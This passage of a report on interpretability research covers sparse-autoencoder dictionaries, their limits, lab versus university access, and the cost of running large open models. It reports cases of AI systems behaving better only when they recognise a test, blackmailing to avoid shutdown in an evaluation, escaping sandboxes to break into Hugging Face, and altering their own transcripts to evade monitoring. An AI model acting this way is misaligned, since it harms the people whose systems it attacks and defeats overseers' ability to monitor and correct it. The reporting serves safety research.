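Anthropic has contributed software instead of dictionaries. In May 2025 it open-sourced a program for circuit tracing, which it had developed for its own closed models. For a given prompt, the program calculates how strongly each active transcoder latent influences the others and the model's next token. It then removes the latents with little influence and draws the rest as an attribution graph. Anthropic hasn't released the transcoders for its Claude models, so outsiders run the program on open-weight models with transcoders from other developers, such as DeepMind's for Gemma 2 2B.

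Many researchers look up latents on Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin that hosts dictionaries from many groups. Each latent has a page with the passages that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can type in a sentence and see which latents it activates, without downloading the model or the dictionary. DeepMind used the site for its public demonstration of Gemma Scope, and the Neuronpedia team later built displays of attribution graphs for Gemma Scope 2.

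### What the makers decide

DeepMind released Gemma Scope under a more permissive license than Gemma 2 itself, so anyone can modify and republish the dictionaries if they give credit. In practice, most users have to accept the makers' choice of sites, widths and sparsity, because changing any of these means training a new dictionary.

These choices affect which experiments are possible. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied how a dictionary's errors change with its width and sparsity. They concentrated on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where Gemma Scope has the most dictionaries. They left Llama Scope out of this part of the study because it had too few settings to compare.

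A limited choice of layers can also make a result hard to interpret. In a benchmark for controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in, steering with a direction calculated from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while steering with sparse autoencoder latents scored 42.3. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that each method's best result came from a different layer and that the two methods had different layers available. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the dictionaries.

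A dictionary's performance also depends on its training text. DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and Gemma Scope 2 uses the Gemma 3 equivalent. Google has published neither dataset. When Lieberum and colleagues tested the first suite on different parts of the Pile, it did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, which contains multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They suspected that the training text was mostly English. A researcher studying how Gemma handles Portuguese can measure how poor the reconstructions are, but can't check how much Portuguese the dictionary was trained on.

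Dictionaries may also miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained 71% of the variation, but three of them, including the kind used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common directions. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the test shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

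If a researcher finds no latent for a concept in Gemma Scope, the model may not represent the concept, the concept may have been too rare in the training text, or the dictionary may have been too small to include it. The cause may also be absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words beginning with E might stay inactive on "elephant" because the latent for elephants already carries that information. With a fully open model such as OLMo, a group could count how often the concept appears in the training text and train a new dictionary on passages that contain it.

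### The part that dictionaries miss

Engels and colleagues, two of whom were at MIT, studied the reconstruction error, x − x̂, directly. They ran text from the Pile through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 sets of activations, along with the errors that released dictionaries made on them. If a dictionary's errors were random noise, nobody could predict them from the activations.

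The dictionaries' errors were quite predictable. A linear formula applied to the original activations explained 70% to 95% of the variation in their size. The full error, including its direction, was harder to predict, and the share explained varied from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. Wide dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones.

Engels and colleagues then separated the error into a part that a linear formula could predict and a part that it couldn't. The second part is

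1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx),

where Bx is the best linear prediction of the error and R² is the share of the variation in x that the sum of the two terms explains. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries got wider, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Only the predictable part shrank. If this pattern continues, a wider dictionary can't eliminate the error, however much its makers spend. A slower, more thorough method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

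The contents of the unpredictable part are less certain. The team trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope dictionary. These autoencoders left 59% of the unpredictable part unexplained, compared with 54% of the predictable part. This fits the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered concepts, but the difference is small.

The missing part can distort an experiment. Suppose a researcher switches off one latent, rebuilds the activations from the others and puts the result into the model. The model's answer may change because of the latent, or because the reconstruction also left out everything the dictionary fails to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activations:

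x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f),

where f′ is the edited list of latent strengths. The reconstruction error then stays in place and can't cause the change in the answer. The edited activations may still be unlike any that the model normally produces, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model uses the latent in the same way by itself.

### Whether latents are basic units

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a complete set of the basic concepts a model works with, none of which would break down into simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties, mostly on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents, but also on two from Gemma Scope.

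Researchers tested whether a dictionary was complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. Adding a latent improves the reconstruction if it carries new information, and worsens it if it only repeats what the smaller dictionary already covers, because that information is then counted twice. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was missing some concepts altogether.

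Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with one. The loss includes a penalty for every active latent, so training favours the combinations even though they contain no new information.

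To look for such combinations, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. When the team gave descriptions of a latent's parts to GPT-4o mini, it picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

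The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variation in the latents' directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. The experiment shows that many latents are at least partly combinations, but the parts may not be the model's real units, since they come from another sparse autoencoder with its own arbitrary size. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. This is feasible at the two layers where Gemma Scope has a full range of widths, but much harder elsewhere.

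### Comparisons with partly random dictionaries

Dictionary makers usually publish quality scores with their releases, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores mean that a dictionary captures real concepts. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions in which some components were random. One version kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values, and another let each direction move during training but only close to its random starting point. If the usual scores measure how well a dictionary captures real concepts, the partly random versions should score much worse.

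| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents, rated automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small enough to cast doubt on the scores, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones, partly because the comparison versions learned a good deal. In the version with movable directions, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allowed up to 36% of its squared length to come from training. The encoder, which decides when each latent is active, could learn freely. The team also trained its own dictionaries instead of testing Gemma Scope's, though it included the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope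 uses.

### DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope reported that its dictionaries had done badly on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those with a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's refusal. The team compared an ordinary linear probe on the activations of the Gemma 2 9B chat model with probes that could use only a few latents.

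The team expected probes limited to a few latents to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that separate the training examples only by chance. If a few latents captured the relevant concepts, a probe limited to them should have been more likely to ignore the chance patterns. To test this, the team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with types of jailbreak that the training examples didn't include. Some test prompts paired harmful text with a harmless request, such as to repeat the text in capitals.

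Even on the unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single latent separated the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the dictionaries lost information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the fine-tuned dictionaries. The team couldn't tell whether better dictionaries would solve the rest. Harmful intent may not be a concept the model represents with a few basic parts.

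The dictionaries did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such differences also stopped the ordinary probe from using them, so the comparison slightly understates what the dictionaries contributed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many more datasets and reached a similar conclusion. Simpler methods also found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as sparse autoencoders did. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results from sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once it compared them with a strong alternative. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind worked on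 both.

After these and other disappointing results, DeepMind made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues suggested that the field as a whole had invested too much in them.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the probing test showed. Marks argued that even if a sparse autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not do better on unfamiliar prompts. On this view, the test examined whether classifiers should depend on a few concepts, not whether the dictionary had found the right ones. Nanda replied that this was only one of several failures behind the change of priorities. He also thought that a good dictionary should at least have come close to matching the ordinary probe.

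Marks's objection weakens the test as evidence about whether latents match the model's concepts. It matters less to someone who needs to detect harmful requests, because the ordinary probe does that better and with less compute.

### The case for releasing more

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 about nine months after reporting the negative results. The release is compatible with those results because a probe needs labelled examples, while a dictionary can point researchers to something nobody thought to label, as it did with the question marks. Nanda wrote in the exchange with Marks that most of the interesting uses of sparse autoencoders were in discovery and hypothesis generation. Researchers can then test the hypotheses by other means.

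A hypothesis can be useful even if the latent that suggested it combines several concepts or leaves part of the activations unexplained. In Goodfire's study of preference data, for example, the team made predictions from latents, then tested them by running the training. Smith and colleagues note that a dictionary for one model can also help researchers inspect a dataset meant for another, because they are studying the data, not the model.

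Marks also thought dictionaries could help remove a known bias when suitable examples are unavailable. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and the data contained no examples that separated the two. Marks and colleagues removed the bias by reading descriptions of the latents the classifier relied on and switching off the ones about gender. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but maintained that dictionaries could help where no such shortcut exists.

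Releasing dictionaries also lets outsiders test the method itself. Engels and colleagues examined 329 released autoencoders, which would have taken a university group years to train at DeepMind's scale. McDougall and colleagues hope Gemma Scope 2 will help outsiders solve problems such as finding tasks on which dictionaries can be compared with simple alternatives. They are less interested in new designs for sparse autoencoders than in tracing circuits and finding out why models behave strangely.

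## How work divides between universities and frontier labs

Frontier labs do much of their interpretability research on the closed models they sell, because their staff can read and change those models' activations. University groups work mostly on open models. Labs and universities use many of the same methods, and researchers often move between the two.

### Studies of production models

In 2023 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions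 explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

One latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Other latents responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without actually lying. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million latents in use.

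For safety and competitive reasons, Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some graphs, so outsiders can't calculate what a similar project would cost.

In 2025 Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated latents for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with latents for California, it answered "Sacramento".

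A smaller study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined how the same model withholds information. The team wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended harm. Claude answered every question correctly without the statement but only 48.1% with it, about the same as guessing. Latents that detect harm interacted with a refusal latent, so certain attention heads attended less to the correct option. Suppressing that single refusal latent raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. A university group could have measured the drop in accuracy through the API but could not have found the latent behind it.

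### Checks before release and monitoring

Labs also use interpretability to decide whether a model is safe to release. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal representations related to being tested. When they suppressed these, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this work had influenced his team's plans.

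Anthropic used a newer method in its checks on Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In the Opus audit, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this anywhere. The team checked its findings with other methods, which was necessary because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a description for being true.

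Dictionaries are still part of this work. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 that found several similar-looking latents related to desperation. The team wanted to know which of them could affect behaviour in a test where an AI assistant can avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. The team listed each latent's strongest connections to later latents, and only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that latent made Haiku blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not.

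The connections were less informative in a broader test. Claude Opus 4.7 was shown groups of three to five latents and had to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. Adding the connections to the usual descriptions improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5.

Anthropic also monitors models after release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of this monitoring, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

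### What university groups do more of

Universities do more of the work that tests whether interpretability methods can be trusted. Some of this work is theoretical, such as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Université Grenoble Alpes. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

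Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which would mean comparing it with specific alternatives, reporting its uncertainty, and checking whether the evidence could identify a single explanation. Researchers can do much of this on very small networks.

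Other university work compares methods. For example, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, led by MIT researchers, compared probes. The same year, researchers from Northeastern University, the Technion and other institutions released MIB, a benchmark that tests methods for finding circuits and concepts on a common set of tasks and open models. In its tests of locating concepts, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the model's raw neurons.

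The additional Pythia training runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), a project led from the University of Amsterdam, are typical of university research on training dynamics. Circuit studies outside frontier labs also tend to use small models. For example, Yan and colleagues' 2026 search for the layers where Qwen recalls memorised answers used a model with 7 billion parameters.

Outsiders can also test the evidence behind a lab's claims without access to the lab's model. To show that some of their latents were interpretable, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched each latent's description. The passages that activated the latents most strongly all received high ratings. But Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries for open models scored almost as well on automatic ratings as fully trained ones, so high ratings are weak evidence that a dictionary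 has found a model's own concepts. Templeton and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on ratings, because changing the latents changed Claude's behaviour. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries with partly random ones, because the company hasn't released the model or its dictionaries.

Companies also do some of this checking. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method to a case where researchers already knew the answer.

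### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic used to be more ambitious about interpretability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that there was a real possibility of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. Its interpretability team's main project was to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour.

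On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had grown. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss important parts of it. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The team will continue some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

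DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). So two of the main sources of university groups' methods and tools have moved away from the research programme that produced them.

The change of priorities will probably affect outside researchers gradually. Existing public dictionaries and circuit-tracing software will keep working, but a dictionary fits only the model it was trained on. Researchers will need new dictionaries to use the same methods on the next generation of open models, and most universities can't afford full suites. But a change of priorities doesn't have to end the releases. DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 in the same month that it explained its new approach.

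Anthropic has also released tools from its newer research, including code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for popular open models. These autoencoders are harder for a university to train itself than dictionaries are. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder's two copies of the model would have about 18 billion weights in total, roughly 19 times as many as a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents. Outsiders may therefore depend more on ready-made autoencoders than they did on ready-made dictionaries.

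Universities could continue the earlier programme, since academics can work on questions that take longer than 18 months. They would lack the labs' computing power, but some researchers think the task is easier than it looked. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, disputes the main argument for dictionaries, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of the early evidence came from an image model called InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data. Cammarata reports that most neurons are also understandable in much larger models, but calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is right, university groups could study neurons directly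 and would no longer need dictionaries, though they would still need the models' weights.

### Researchers who work on both sides

The division between universities and labs is less clear for researchers than for models. Many of the papers in CSET's sample had both academic and company authors. Sharkey and colleagues included researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, and several at independent organisations such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research.

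Researchers also move from universities to labs. Joshua Engels was at MIT when he studied the errors of DeepMind's dictionaries, and by December 2025 he had joined the DeepMind team. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the MIT study that found little advantage in sparse autoencoders, is now a lead author on Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. Labs evidently hire people who have criticised their methods. This may improve the labs' research, but it also takes experienced critics out of universities.

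Fellowships bring other researchers into a lab's projects. Anthropic developed the J-lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version from a fellowship project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The new version leaves out noisy data that had spoiled the original's averages and adds another improvement posted on the online forum LessWrong. Anthropic and Ayonrinde released the code with a demonstration on a Qwen model, so anyone can test it. An earlier fellowship project, described in the June edition, was on sparse autoencoders.

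Some professors hold both a university post and a company job. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) writes as a Cornell professor and clearly discloses a job at DeepMind. The essay calls open models a lifeline for academic research and examines what OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Hugging Face stand to gain from their positions on such models. It deliberately doesn't discuss Google, which develops Gemma, so readers miss one of the companies that matter most to the subject.

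Independent groups such as Goodfire are neither universities nor frontier labs, though they may not stay independent. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI.

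### The conflict of interest

In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller argues that a company studying its own product has a financial reason to present it as understandable and under control. The argument concerns Anthropic's research on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found internal representations of emotions such as fear and desperation and reported that they affect what the model does. Moller is concerned about the research's emphasis and its implication that the people who found the mechanism can be trusted to manage the system, but doesn't accuse the company of inventing results.

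One piece of Moller's evidence, a "Try Claude" button at the top of the page about emotions, is weak because the button also appears on Anthropic's other pages, including *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The argument about trust is more serious but difficult to test. Anthropic publishes plenty of unflattering results, such as the latent that makes Haiku blackmail people. Moller would answer that evidence of hidden dangers also helps the company, because it makes those who can look inside the model seem indispensable. If good and bad results both count as promotion, no publication could show that the company is impartial. It is possible, however, to test whether anyone else can check the result. Moller points out that the deepest research requires access that outsiders lack, so the company also controls which of its claims others can examine.

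Labs publish their methods and tools, and outsiders use them to criticise the labs. For example, Engels and colleagues found systematic errors in dictionaries that DeepMind had released, and DeepMind itself published disappointing results about them. Anthropic introduced many researchers to the methods that Korznikov and colleagues later tested against random versions. Because these criticisms concern methods, they can lower confidence in a claim about Claude without showing whether the claim is true.

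### The July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI tests both arguments. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigators' evidence, which was mainly a message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete their own transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators couldn't give new prompts to the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for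 the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

The case supports the worry about access. The investigators could not compare the agents' written reasoning with the model's activations, and they relied on OpenAI's statement that the model was unavailable. The case gives less support to the worry that companies flatter their products. OpenAI didn't offer a reassuring account of the model's internals, and it acknowledged that its current system for monitoring written reasoning had not been running. OpenAI estimated that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

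Published tools couldn't help here because they all need access to a model's activations. Even with that access, they might not have been enough. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning. Anthropic has since used interpretability to investigate incidents involving its own models, but a university group can't repeat those investigations.

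Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents. They would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. If they could also run their own experiments on the models' activations, the plan would resolve much of the concern about access. Academics outside the chosen organisations would still have to rely on what the evaluators could publish.

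## What university researchers cannot study

University groups may be unable to examine a model because its developer keeps it secret or because it is too large for them to run. Secrecy is mainly a problem with frontier labs' products, and size is a problem with the largest open-weight models, which few can run even though anyone can download them.

### What developers keep secret

Most obviously, university researchers lack the weights of the strongest models. Companies also withhold records that researchers would need even if they had the weights.

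| What the developer withholds | A question outsiders can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest models | How does a model do a task that no open model can do? |
| Pretraining data | Did the model work out an answer or recall it? |
| Post-training data and steps | Which stage taught a chatbot to flatter its users? |
| Full reasoning records | Did an agent write down a plan to break a rule before breaking it? |
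| Usage logs | How often does a fault from laboratory tests occur in ordinary use? |

Explaining why a deployed model misbehaved usually requires several of these at once. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, counted a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026. Suppose an outside group wanted to know whether one of these agents internally represented its action as forbidden. With the weights and the complete transcript, the group could run the text through the model again, even months later, and record nearly the same activations.

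Running a model on only the visible part of a transcript would produce different activations, because the model also processes its own written reasoning. Developers of closed models usually show customers only a summary of this reasoning, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, returns its reasoning along with each answer, according to the company's *Kimi K3*.

Usage logs would be hard to release under any policy because they contain customers' private conversations. Researchers can use public collections of conversations instead, as DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2. These are enough to study what a model does with realistic prompts, but researchers can't use them to measure how often a particular product's users encounter a fault.

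The training data for most open-weight models is also secret, though fully open models such as Olmo 3 are an exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Outsiders also can't study models that a lab uses only internally. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an essay on an online forum, reported that in late June the public could not get access to the most powerful internal models at any price, and that almost no outside safety groups had access either. Labs have released stronger models since, but their staff can still study a new model before outsiders can even prompt it.

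### The benchmark gap

On benchmarks, the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

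If these figures are a guide, an ability that only closed models have today will probably appear in an open-weight model within half a year. Keeping weights secret then delays research on that ability more than it prevents the research. Waiting for an open-weight model doesn't help with questions about a particular product, since a different model with the same score may not share the fault that researchers want to explain. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

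For most university groups, however, three months is far too optimistic, because that figure is based on a model they can't run on their own equipment.

### The memory needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model's availability and its accessibility. A developer makes a model available by publishing it, but people can use it only if they have the hardware and skills to run it.

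Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, explains. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which probably makes it the largest open-weight model. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, it needs

2.8 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes.

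At 4 bits per weight, it needs a quarter of that, or 1.4 terabytes. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. They put early 2025 prices at about $25,000 for an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, and about $32,000 for an H200, which has 141 gigabytes. The table applies these figures to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
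|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| Weights plus 20% | 6.7 terabytes | 1.7 terabytes |
| H100s needed | 84 | 21 |
| Cost of the H100s | $2.1 million | $525,000 |
| H200s needed | 48 | 12 |
| Cost of the H200s | $1.5 million | $384,000 |

Servers, networking and electricity cost extra. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, needs at least 11 H100 GPUs at 16-bit precision, or 12 to process the longest texts it can handle.

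The 4-bit figures are more relevant for Kimi K3 because Moonshot AI trained it to work with 4-bit weights from the start of post-training. Lowering the precision of a model's weights only after training can make it less accurate. Newer processors also reduce the number of machines needed. Dell lists the model as compatible with a server that has eight Nvidia B300s, whose combined memory of about 2.3 terabytes is enough for the 4-bit weights.

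Renting is cheaper for a short project. H100s usually come in machines of eight, so a group would need three machines, or 24 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate Ai2 used to estimate the cost of Olmo 3, they would cost about $1,150 a day. A well-funded group could afford a week of experiments, but a doctoral student who needs the model for a year could not afford to rent for that long.

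Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and use 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. This greatly reduces the computation but doesn't reduce the memory much, because the computer has to keep every expert loaded in case the next token needs it.

### Activations, dictionaries and gradients

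Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 7,168 activations per token at the end of each. If K3.1 Pro has the same dimensions, as seems likely, a researcher can estimate how much storage an experiment needs:

| Experiment | Activations stored | Storage at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Training probes on 4,000 prompts | Last token of each prompt, every layer | 5.3 gigabytes |
| Training one small dictionary | 500 million tokens, one layer | 7.2 terabytes |
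| Training a dictionary for every layer | 8 billion tokens, every layer | 10.7 petabytes |

The activations for the probes would fit on a memory stick. The last experiment would need about half as much storage as all of the first Gemma Scope, even though it would cover only one site per layer.

Computing the activations for a single small dictionary is manageable with 24 H100s. The model performs about two operations per active weight for each token, or about 10²⁰ operations for 500 million tokens. Under good conditions, the GPUs could do this in about three hours, though mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently.

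The dictionary could also be small. With 131,072 latents, it would have about 1.9 billion weights and take up 3.8 gigabytes, but nobody knows whether that would be enough latents for a model with trillions of parameters. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. A dictionary of that size for Kimi would have 487 billion weights and take up almost a terabyte, not counting the extra memory for training.

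Retraining is much harder. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same ratio, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 22 terabytes, the combined memory of roughly 280 H100s. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by training a small set of additional weights, but they still have to load the model.

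A group with enough processors must still get the experiment to work across all of them. Software for serving large models usually has no simple way to stop at a layer and change its activations, and parts of the same layer may be on different machines. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. Hardware has improved since then, but Kimi is 28 times that size.

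Like Olmicro, Kimi is a hybrid, so tools built for standard attention heads are less useful for studying it. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention instead of ordinary attention. Wen Zhou (2026) reports for the Chinese technology site IT Home that K3.1 Pro also replaces some of the remaining full-attention layers with a sparse version.

### Experiments on remote models

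Researchers can avoid these hardware costs by running experiments on a model that someone else hosts. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project with funding from the US National Science Foundation, loads large open-weight models onto its own processors and lets many researchers share the models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the free programming library researchers use to access it.

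In the patching experiment with the capitals of Italy and France, for example, the researcher would write code specifying the layer to patch and requesting the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". NNsight turns these instructions into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points in the model's computation where each one belongs, and sends it to NDIF instead of running the code immediately. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs, combines the results from its processors and returns only what the researcher asked to save. Here that is a few numbers, though the computation may have involved hundreds of billions of weights.

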